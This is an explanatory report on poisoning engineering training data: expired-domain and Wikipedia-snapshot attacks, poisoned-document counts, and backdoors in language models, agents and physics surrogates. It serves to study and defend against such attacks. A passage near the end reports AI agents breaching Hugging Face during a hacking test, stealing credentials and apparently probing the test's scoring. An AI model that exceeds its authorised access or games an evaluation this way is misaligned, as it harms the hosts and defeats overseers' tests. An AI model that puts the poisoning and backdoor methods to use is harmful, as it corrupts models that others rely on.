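# Data poisoning of engineering training data, and cryptographic provenance for datasets and blueprints

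## What is engineering training data, and what counts as poisoning it?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model learns something its developer did not intend. Engineering data means files that describe or predict how a manufactured product behaves, or how to make it: simulation results, CAD models, drawings, hardware description code, toolpaths for machine tools, and test and sensor records. Models trained on such files predict airflow, write circuit code, propose part shapes and warn of failing pumps. Many of the files come from shared archives and public repositories. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, points out that a model works out its rules from the examples it is given, so anyone who can tamper with those examples can change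 how it makes decisions.

### Kinds of engineering data

Of all engineering training data, simulation results take the most resources to produce. A numerical solver calculates how a fluid, a sound wave or a heated plate will behave by stepping the governing equations forward on a grid, and a high-quality run can take months of supercomputer time. A surrogate model is a learned model that replaces the solver by predicting its output. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) provides 15 terabytes of solver output for training such models, in 16 datasets that range from fluid flow and acoustic scattering to exploding stars. The surrogate usually predicts the next snapshot from the current one, then uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this until it has produced the whole run. It isn't given the equations, so it learns the physics entirely from whatever the stored snapshots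 contain.

Hardware description code specifies a digital circuit in text, most often in a language called Verilog. Language models learn to write it from examples, but public examples are scarce because companies keep most of their designs private. *VeriLadder* (2026) surveys the datasets researchers have built in response. Some researchers collected files from GitHub and textbooks, some asked a commercial language model to write both the exercise and the answer, and some collected real code and had a model describe it. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used the third method in *OpenRTLSet* and released more than 131,000 Verilog modules, each a self-contained block of a circuit.

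The main public source of training data for geometry models is ABC, a collection of 1 million CAD models from online repositories. *GenCAD* (2024) describes it as the largest collection of its kind. *AI+CAD Data Representation Architecture* (2026) points out that in ABC, "CAD model" means only a shape defined by its boundary surfaces. The collection has no labels or design history, so a file for a bracket gives its shape but not the load the bracket has to carry.

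Monitoring models learn from sensor records to tell healthy machines from failing ones. The *Marine Engine Fault Dataset* (2026) holds measurements from an engine on a test platform, with one file of fault-free running and separate files for five fault scenarios. Such open data is scarce. *FactoryNet* (2026), a collection that covers several types of machine, still lists among its comparisons a set of bearing vibration recordings from 2000.

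### From an author's file to a model's output

Suppose an engineer writes a Verilog file containing a timer and a counter, and puts it on GitHub under a permissive licence. The pipeline Wang and colleagues describe would download the file, split it into its two modules, remove the comments, standardise the spacing, and store each module as one line of a large text file, along with its name and its input and output pins. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, would then write a plain-English description of each module. The pairs of description and code would be used to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a specialised dataset. When someone else later asks the fine-tuned model for a counter, it writes one.

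By then the engineer's file has lost its comments and gained a description that the engineer never saw. A model writes this description from the code, so if the counter wraps round one step early, the description may present the fault as intended, or may miss it and describe a correct counter. Either way, a faulty example enters the training corpus, the full set of data used to train a model.

Datasets are also built from other datasets. *VeriThoughts* (2025) recounts that an early scrape of about 108,000 Verilog files from GitHub was used to train the model VeriGen, and that MG-Verilog was then built from the same scrape, with corrected syntax. The CAD dataset DeepCAD, which contains 178,000 models with their construction steps, derives from ABC. *Automated CAD Modeling Sequence Generation from Text Descriptions* (2025) describes how researchers then generated a new mesh file for each DeepCAD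 model, followed by images from nine viewpoints and a cloud of 8,000 points. A change to a file in an early dataset can spread to all the datasets derived from it, but a later repair to the original file does not automatically reach them.

Unlike training data, which shapes a model, an inference input is given to a finished model in use, such as a drawing attached to a question, a retrieved document, or a live sensor reading. The engineer's counter would be one if a colleague pasted it into a prompt and asked the model to extend it. A tampered inference input spoils the answers that depend on it, whereas a tampered training file can affect everyone who uses the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates the two in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defines poisoning as an attack at the training stage. In monitoring, inference inputs often become training data later,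 because operators retrain detectors on readings collected in service.

An attacker might also interfere with the training procedure itself and hand over a finished, compromised model. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this model poisoning in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. In data poisoning, the victim runs an uncompromised training procedure on corrupted data.

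### Three aims

NIST classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning, its term for general degradation, makes the model bad at everything. For example, if someone scrambled the stored temperatures throughout an archive of heat-flow simulations, a surrogate model trained on that archive would be unusable. This is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice because the ordinary performance figures drop sharply.

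A targeted error leaves the model accurate except on inputs the attacker has chosen. In the single-author preprint *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) tested this on about 9,600 roadside microphone recordings of passing vehicles in Melbourne, divided into six classes. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars caused the trained model to classify 95.7% of unseen trucks as cars. The factory equivalent would be a monitoring model that recognises every type of bearing fault except one.

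A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators* (Liu and Liang, 2026) describes planting such faults in surrogates. Solver archives often store the same case computed at several values of a physical parameter, such as viscosity, the thickness of a fluid. Liu and Liang added a small artificial bump to some inputs and paired them with the stored solution for the wrong viscosity. The trained surrogate gave the right flow for ordinary inputs, but for marked inputs it gave a valid flow for the wrong viscosity. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical wing optimiser that uses such a surrogate and accepts a design from which the air will separate in flight.

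An attacker can poison a dataset without controlling its labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies examples and the labels come from elsewhere. NIST gives the example of malware that attackers submit and others classify. A contributor to a public Verilog repository is in much the same position, because the contributor writes the code and somebody else's language model writes the description.

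### Why accuracy can stay high

Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues extend attack success rate to targeted errors by treating an unmodified input as one whose trigger changes nothing. For Dahme's trucks, the rate is then the share that the model classifies as cars.

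A targeted error can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged because each class affects overall accuracy only in proportion to its share of the test set. If class *k* makes up a share β*ₖ* of the test set and the model gets a share *aₖ* of that class right, overall accuracy is the sum of β*ₖaₖ* over all classes. An attack that spoils only one class changes one term, so accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share. Trucks were 2.7% of the Melbourne clips, so a model that misclassified every truck would lose at most 2.7 percentage points, and different training runs of the same model can easily vary by that much. Faults that matter to safety tend to be rare in the records, which makes errors in those classes easy to hide.

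Dahme reports that accuracy stayed at its clean value of 87.6%, but misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by two or three points unless the clean model already got many of them wrong. The preprint doesn't report accuracy by class, which would settle the question. The heaviest attack also reportedly relabels 192 trucks, more than the roughly 182 that the preprint lists in the training data. The bound on accuracy loss is sound despite these problems. The 48 labels were 0.5% of the whole dataset but about a quarter of the truck labels.

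Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their inputs don't contain the trigger. In one problem Liu and Liang tried, the spread of a substance carried along by a flow, the attack succeeded on every triggered test input, while the error on ordinary inputs was about 0.3%. A surrogate outputs a field of numbers rather than a class, so they counted the attack as successful when the prediction was closer to the solution for the wrong viscosity than to the correct one. They add that a high success rate is weak evidence on its own, because the predictions of a model that is merely inaccurate can also be closer to the wrong solution.

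An attempted backdoor can also produce a targeted error that doesn't depend on the trigger. When Dahme added a small patch to the poisoned truck recordings as a trigger, the model misclassified 94.87% of patched trucks as cars, and the same share of unpatched ones. Too few clean truck recordings remained for the model to learn what a truck sounds like, so the trigger made no difference. Anyone who reports a backdoor therefore has to show that the error doesn't occur without the trigger.

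### Poisoning, honest error and drift

Engineering data contains many mistakes that nobody planted. For *VerilogDB*, Calzada, Ibnat and colleagues (2025) ran about 72,600 Verilog modules from GitHub through automatic checks for duplicates, syntax and whether a tool could turn the code into logic gates. The finished dataset holds 20,392 modules, including some from a hardware archive and university courses. Many of the removed modules were harmless duplicates, so the difference is not a count of errors, but it gives an idea of the state of the raw data.

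Not every deliberate alteration is poisoning. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) used records from a pump in a petrochemical plant. The researchers filtered out known logging errors and sensor glitches. Then, because real failures were scarce, they changed some readings to exceed safe limits. The same edits would count as poisoning if an outsider had made them in secret. The definition depends on what the developer intended, which a data file does not record.

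Data drift is a change over time in the data that reaches a working model, so that it no longer resembles the training data. It can happen because machines wear, plants change suppliers or somebody replaces a sensor. NSA's rule of thumb, that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker, is unreliable in both directions. Drift can be abrupt, and the same guide lists among its causes a switch of units from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight. Attacks can also be gradual. Operators retrain the detectors that guard industrial control systems to keep up with drift, and NIST describes attacks that exploit this. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, until the detector accepts a real attack as normal.

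Suppose a pump record gives a discharge pressure of 6 bar where a gauge should have shown 5. Some instruments measure pressure above that of the atmosphere and others measure it from a vacuum, and the two scales differ by about one bar. A technician may have exported a single run on the wrong scale, which is honest error. The plant may have changed its instruments in March, raising every reading since then by one bar, which is drift. Or someone may have added a bar to the records of a failing pump so that a model would learn to treat its low pressure as healthy, which is poisoning. The number is the same in each case, and a model trained on it learns the same thing, but the cause matters a great deal to the developer. A technician's errors aren't aimed at particular records, and the large ones stand out as outliers. An attacker can choose the records that do the most harm and keep every value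 within the range that a data filter accepts.

### Unchanged, genuine, traceable, correct

Since the value alone does not settle the matter, a developer has to ask about the file. Four concepts are easy to confuse. Integrity is whether the file has changed since a stated moment. Authenticity is whether it comes from the person or body named as its issuer. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who changed it and how. Correctness is whether the content accurately describes its subject.

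Official definitions do not always separate them. NSA's definition of data integrity, taken from the US intelligence community, begins with the degree to which data "can be trusted due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage", then adds the narrower sense of data that has not changed unexpectedly in transit. The narrower sense is the useful one because a test can establish it.

A laboratory might publish a solver archive in March after someone slipped in an answer for the wrong viscosity in February. A developer who downloads the archive in June can compare its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and confirm that nothing has changed since March, but the wrong answer was already there. A digital signature can show that the laboratory signed the archive with its key, but the laboratory did so in good faith, unaware of the wrong answer. A record of how each answer came to be paired with its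 input would help more. Liu and Liang say that their attack should fail where such a record cryptographically ties every pair to its intended parameter and its original case. But a record can be incomplete, or false from the start, and the same NSA guide warns that provenance metadata alone does not tell a user whether content is true. To check whether the flow is right for that viscosity, somebody has to run the solver again or measure a real flow.

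A file can also be correct even if it fails the other questions. An unsigned drawing of unknown origin may be accurate to the micron. After Wang and colleagues' pipeline removes the comments from the engineer's counter, the file no longer matches the original on GitHub byte for byte, but its logic is the same. Engineering data goes through so many legitimate conversions that a developer often shouldn't expect a file to be unchanged, and needs to know which changes were made.

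### What physics can check

Engineering data has an advantage over most training data because developers can test it. They can rerun a simulation, run a circuit in a simulator, or check whether a solid model's surface is fully closed, whereas no experiment can settle whether a film review is favourable. Calzada and colleagues automatically checked tens of thousands of modules with free tools.

Such checks tend to establish that a design is possible, not that it is the one somebody wanted. The same team found projects that could contain two modules with the same name, such as one counter that counts to 256 and another that counts to 512. Both are valid circuits, and only the specification determines which belongs in the product. *AI+CAD Data Representation Architecture* notes that generated CAD shapes can look convincing but fall short on accuracy, validity or manufacturability. A flow with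 the wrong viscosity is smooth and obeys the equations of fluid motion, so it may well pass a test for smoothness or general good behaviour.

Stronger checks take more work, and how much depends on the data. Recomputing a few entries of a solver archive is reasonable, but recomputing all of them would use up the computing time that surrogates are trained to save. Sensor records are harder to check because nobody can rerun the original events, and the best available test is to compare them with records from other instruments that were running at the time. Errors that pass these checks may not be noticed until late. In ordinary software, a compiler or a crash often exposes a mistake, but Calzada and colleagues warn that a mistake in hardware code can pass through synthesis, the step that turns code into gates, and end up in the working device.

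## How does poisoned data get into a training set, and how little is enough?

To poison a model, an attacker first has to add files to its training data, usually without any access to the developer's computers. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to get files into a training corpus. Both exploit the delay between when one person looks at the data and when another copies it.

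### Buying expired web domains

Maintainers publish many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the images from those addresses. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves. The content at an address can change after the list is published. In split-view poisoning, an attacker uses this so that later downloaders get a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

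The simplest way is to buy an expired domain that the dataset links to. Holders rent domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can take over the domain and decide what every address on it returns. The buyer doesn't need to know when a victim will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new content.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022 from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. A budget of $1,000 bought more, from 0.02% to 0.79% according to the paper's text, but from 0.01% to 0.61% according to its table.

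Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest domains had expired by the time it came out.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect of poisoning, they used a local copy of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. They replaced 1,000 of the images, or 0.00025%, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time, and made a content filter flag a chosen image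 as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The attacker in this test could not change any captions, but could choose domains whose captions already suited the attack.

An engineering dataset published as a list of links to code repositories would have the same weakness, unlike an archive such as The Well, which distributes the solver output itself.

### Editing just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers complete copies, called snapshots, for download. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would probably not appear in a snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes the edit shortly before the copying process reaches the page. The snapshot then permanently contains the false version, even if editors later revert the edit on the live site.

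Carlini and colleagues could usually use the previous snapshot of English Wikipedia to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when the next one would reach a given article. In 2022, a snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software went through the articles in order of ID number at a steady pace, and took nearly a day.

They made no edits themselves, but estimated what an attacker could achieve. An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot is taken, or so early that somebody reverts it first. In their records, about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. They estimated that, averaged over all articles, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot if the attacker timed them as well as possible.

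The paper gives reasons why this figure, often quoted as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, may be too high or too low. Limits on editing speed and bans on abusive addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below it, and the researchers chose the lead time with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again. Most of the smaller Wikipedias they studied in other languages were easier targets because their snapshots were more predictable. The median across those Wikipedias was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%.

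An engineering archive would be open to the same attack if it let users edit files and released copies on a known schedule.

### Crawls, contributions and insiders

A web crawl collects pages automatically from across the internet. The NSA considers crawls riskier than curated datasets because there is no trusted curator to notice a malicious edit and no original version to compare a page with. It recommends checking for consensus, for example by trusting a caption only if many different websites pair it with the same image. This works poorly for much engineering data, because a laboratory's fatigue test may appear on only one website and may be the only test of its kind.

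Developers filter crawled text before they train on it, so a poisoned page may not reach the model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 paper by Victoria Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can get into realistic crawl pipelines.

An attacker who contributes files doesn't have to buy anything or time the attack. They can put a circuit module in a public repository under an ordinary account and wait for somebody to collect it, which makes malicious contributors a particular concern for hardware code. Developers also hire outside contractors to write fine-tuning examples, and one of those contractors could be an attacker.

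Carlini and colleagues assumed that everyone who maintains or distributes a dataset is honest. But a dishonest insider can change the data directly. An intruder on the network can too, and the NSA tells developers to guard against both from the moment they take data in. An archive is especially vulnerable to tampering while it is being assembled, because if a maintainer swaps two solver outputs before publication, there is no earlier public version to compare against.

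### What has changed since 2023

The $60 and 6.5% figures apply to the web as it was in 2022 and 2023. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a hash of each image. The team also added an option to the most popular download tool to compare each image with its hash and reject any that have changed. Split-view poisoning no longer works against people who use that check on those datasets.

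Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the paper suggests copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that trusted editors can correct it. It estimates that waiting one day rather than five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught in time from 50% to 90%. NSA's guidance of May 2025 makes similar recommendations and still calls both attacks viable threats, but it repeats the 2023 costs and shares without new measurements.

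### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training corpus. In earlier experiments on pretraining, a language model's first and longest stage of training, they assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. Larger models train on more text, so by this measure they should be harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget, so the largest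 model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, so each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. The team gave the models 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the attack had clearly worked. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100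 the attack failed at every size.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which came to 260 billion tokens (13 billion × 20), and 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents, for the largest model. Souly and colleagues estimate that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public corpus for training language models. That is over a thousand times the share that worked on the largest model.

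They saw the same pattern with a second behaviour, a switch from English to German. For this test, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and the rate made little difference. When they put many poisoned examples into one training step, the attack needed more of them. They tentatively suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

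The study tested only simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the largest models in use are far bigger. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work had found harder to plant than gibberish. The company also argues that the attacker's main obstacle was getting any chosen page into the corpus, not the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. That obstacle is only partly reassuring for engineering data, because public repositories accept files from almost anyone.

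### What further training does to a backdoor

A model usually goes through several more stages of training before anyone uses it. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also fine-tuned a model on all of the poisoned examples first and then on clean data, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after about 100,000 clean examples.

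A direct correction worked much faster. When the team fine-tuned a poisoned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, on German questions with English answers, about 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. A similar correction reduced the rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the team knew that the backdoor produced German, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write such examples.

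In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could teach a model a more dangerous behaviour, running the attacker's command when it meets the trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. Three further stages of clean training then turned the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, since a real agent would meet the trigger many times.

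The backdoor survived all three stages. In the largest model, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of folder name found in users' own requests, compared with 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in the agent's input. Success rose with model size in every configuration. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. After pretraining, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of the same size.

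The team then lowered the amount of poison, using the rare-string trigger and a single training run at each level. The success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, but only 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. That was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues had needed for gibberish, but these documents were much shorter. They came to about 500,000 tokens in total, roughly the same as in the gibberish attack.

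This seriously qualifies the idea that 250 documents are enough, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus size fixed, so the number and the share fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that the number needed varies with the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows.

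### Counts in fine-tuning

Most engineering models that write code are fine-tuned from a general language model, so the fine-tuning results are the most relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

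They also fitted a formula to the Llama results. For *p* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the attack success rate is roughly 0.86 ÷ *n*ˣ, where *x* = 0.86ᵖ. Each extra poisoned example makes *x* 14% smaller, which quickly cancels the effect of a large *n*. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so these numbers are only rough estimates.

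Other teams have found the same pattern with different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to make an unauthorised tool call. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the result again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The agents never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000.

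The threshold also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far a model adjusts after each batch of examples. In one set of GPT-3.5 runs, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. Chance also matters near the threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one combination with four random starting points and got success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

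### Why degradation needs a larger share

Clean data weakens an attack when it contradicts the poison. Suppose a model learns a pump's discharge pressure from many records taken under the same conditions, and the correct value is 5 bar. An attacker adds 1 bar to a share *s* of the records. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average, which is 5(1 − *s*) + 6*s* = 5 + *s*. Altering 1% of the records moves the prediction by only 0.01 bar, and adding more clean records makes the shift smaller. To do much damage, the attacker has to alter a large share of the records or use values so extreme that a simple range check would catch them.

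Now suppose that the altered records also contain a marker that no clean record has. Every marked record gives the wrong pressure, however many clean records the dataset contains. A flexible model can learn one answer for marked records and another for the rest, as long as it sees enough examples to connect the marker with the extra bar. Neural networks are more complicated than an average, but this plausibly explains why the success of a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the dataset.

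*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares wrong labels with backdoors on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. Wrong labels visibly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, while backdoors reduced it by at most 1.15 percentage points on the digits and 3.3 on the clothes. The 3.3-point loss came with 20% of the data poisoned, and the attack success rate was above 99%. Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that modern networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen data can cause a targeted mistake.

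There is no single share of poisoned data at which a model becomes useless. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites work that includes the poisoned fraction in formulas that predict a language model's overall performance. Causing targeted errors without a trigger takes an intermediate amount of poisoned data, because the attacker has to outweigh only the clean examples of one class, such as the trucks in Dahme's recordings.

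The share of poisoned examples can also affect how often a backdoor misfires, making the model misbehave without the trigger. Frequent misfires make a backdoor much easier to notice. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. When there were fewer clean examples than poisoned ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

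### Small engineering datasets

None of these fine-tuning experiments used circuits, drawings or simulations, so any conclusion about engineering datasets is an inference. If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned files rather than their share of the dataset, a developer can't prevent it by adding clean files. For example, 250 poisoned modules would make up 1.2% of VerilogDB's 20,392 modules and 0.19% of OpenRTLSet's 131,000, but might work equally well in both.

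An attacker may be able to reach such a count fairly easily, because dataset builders split files into modules and one large repository could supply hundreds of training examples. Removing duplicates would make this harder, since the modules would have to differ from one another.

Small datasets are easier to inspect usefully by hand. If 250 modules were poisoned, a random sample of 300 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them in VerilogDB, and about a 44% chance in OpenRTLSet. The inspector would still have to recognise the fault, which is hard because a well-made poisoned module looks like a working circuit.

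Degrading a model's overall performance also takes less work when the dataset is small. An attacker who needed to spoil 5% of the files would have to alter about 1,000 in VerilogDB and about 6,500 in OpenRTLSet.

A company that checks every file in its own dataset can still inherit a backdoor from the model it starts with. The backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study survived later training on clean data, so the company cannot assume that training on a few thousand clean Verilog modules would remove one. The counts of poisoned examples come mostly from language models, and there is no good reason to expect the same counts for a model that predicts airflow or bearing failures.

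### Evidence outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain by comparing how the images looked, but it was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found about 175 million images that had changed within months, but no such domain. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had carried out a real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

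In July 2026, attackers used a dataset to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing system: a loader that could run code supplied with a dataset, and a flaw in how the system read a configuration file. The attackers ran their own code on a processing machine, stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

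The dataset in this attack did its damage without training any model, so this was not data poisoning. It shows that a dataset can carry a program as well as data, and that just opening one can be dangerous. Hugging Face then blocked both routes. Stolen credentials might also let an intruder alter datasets that thousands of people download. When the company disclosed the breach on 16 July, its investigation was still under way, but it said it had found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or applications.

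In its August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI concluded that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. Neither organisation described the breach as an attempt to corrupt training data.

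None of these works documents a deliberate poisoning of an engineering corpus outside a laboratory. Dahme poisoned data for experiments, as did Liu and Liang. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a developer would have to notice the fault and then show that somebody had put it there on purpose.

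## What happens when a model learns from poisoned simulation data?

A partial differential equation relates the way a quantity changes over time to the way it varies in space. A simple example describes dye in a moving stream. If *u* is the concentration of dye, *c* is the speed of the stream and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the rate at which the dye diffuses, then

∂*u*/∂*t* + *c* ∂*u*/∂*x* = ν ∂²*u*/∂*x*²

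In this advection-diffusion equation, the term with *c* carries the dye along, and the term with ν flattens its peaks. The equation holds for any value of the physical parameter ν, but each value gives a different solution. Suppose the dye starts as a single wave in a channel one unit long and moves at speed 1. After 0.05 units of time, the wave keeps 96% of its height if ν is 0.02, but only 21% if ν is 0.8. Both waves are exact solutions, look equally smooth, and have moved the same distance.

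A neural operator is a network that learns to turn one whole field into another, such as the starting concentration at every grid point into the concentration some time later. Many surrogate models are neural operators. A Fourier neural operator, or FNO, breaks the field into waves of different lengths, adjusts them and adds them back together. A DeepONet combines two networks (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, 2026). One takes the input field's values at fixed points, and the other takes the coordinates where the user wants an answer. The model then multiplies their outputs in pairs and adds up the products.

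To train an operator, a developer needs many pairs of starting fields and solutions. If a solver archive covers several parameter values, each starting field has several solutions, and each solution must stay linked to its case and parameter value. Training code may load only the starting fields and solutions, without the parameter. In Liu and Liang's experiments, the operator never received the parameter ν as an input, so it could learn the right value only from the solutions in its training pairs.

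### A valid solution for the wrong parameter

Liu and Liang call their attack cross-parameter relinking. Let *z* be a case in the archive, *R*(*z*) its stored starting field, and *G*(*z*, λ) the solution of that case for parameter value λ. A clean training pair is

( *R*(*z*), *G*(*z*, λ₁) )

where λ₁ is the intended value. The attacker replaces some of these pairs with

( *T*(*R*(*z*)), *G*(*z*, λ₂) )

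where *T* adds the bump that serves as a trigger and λ₂ is the wrong value. The attacker doesn't run a solver, because the archive already contains the second solution. They do need permission to write to the archive, or control of the software that packages it, along with the identifiers that match cases across parameter values. That points to an insider or an intruder. Someone who can only contribute files of their own would find it much harder.

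The experiments covered 476 campaigns, each a combination of equation, model and attack settings. The team divided the campaigns equally among four equations and ran each campaign from three random starting points, for 1,428 runs in total. Besides advection-diffusion, they used Burgers' equation, in which a wave steepens into a front while viscosity smooths it; a two-dimensional version of the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern ordinary fluids; and Poisson's equation, which describes steady states. The datasets were small, with 1,000 training cases on 64 grid points for the one-dimensional equations and 128 cases on a 24 × 24 grid for Navier-Stokes.

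The FNO gave the clearest results. On advection-diffusion, the backdoor success rate was 1.0000 and the error on ordinary inputs was 0.0034. The output for marked inputs was within 0.6% of the wrong-parameter solution and about 88% away from the right one. On Navier-Stokes, the success rate was also 1.0000, the error on ordinary inputs was 0.0189, and the output for marked inputs was within 3.7% of the wrong-viscosity solution.

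Both results came from conditions that favored the attacker. In the first case, the team poisoned 40% of the pairs, using a wrong parameter 40 times the intended value. In the second, they poisoned 30%, and the wrong parameter was 200 times the intended value. But on Burgers' equation, poisoning only 50 of 1,000 pairs, with a viscosity just five times the intended one, still gave a success rate of 99.8%.

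### Ruling out simpler explanations

A model might give the wrong answer for marked inputs because the bump confuses it, or because the wrong solutions have spoiled its training in general. To rule these out, Liu and Liang compared five ways of altering the training data. The attack itself accounted for 300 campaigns, and each of the four controls for 44. The FNO results on advection-diffusion show the pattern:

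| Altered training pairs | Error on ordinary inputs | Backdoor success rate | Distance from wrong-parameter solution on marked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, with the matching wrong-parameter solution (the attack) | 0.3% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Bump, with the correct solution | 0.2% | 0% | 87.7% |
| No bump, with the matching wrong-parameter solution | 29.2% | 1.3% | 62.7% |
| Bump, with another case's wrong-parameter solution | 1.7% | 100% | 18.4% |
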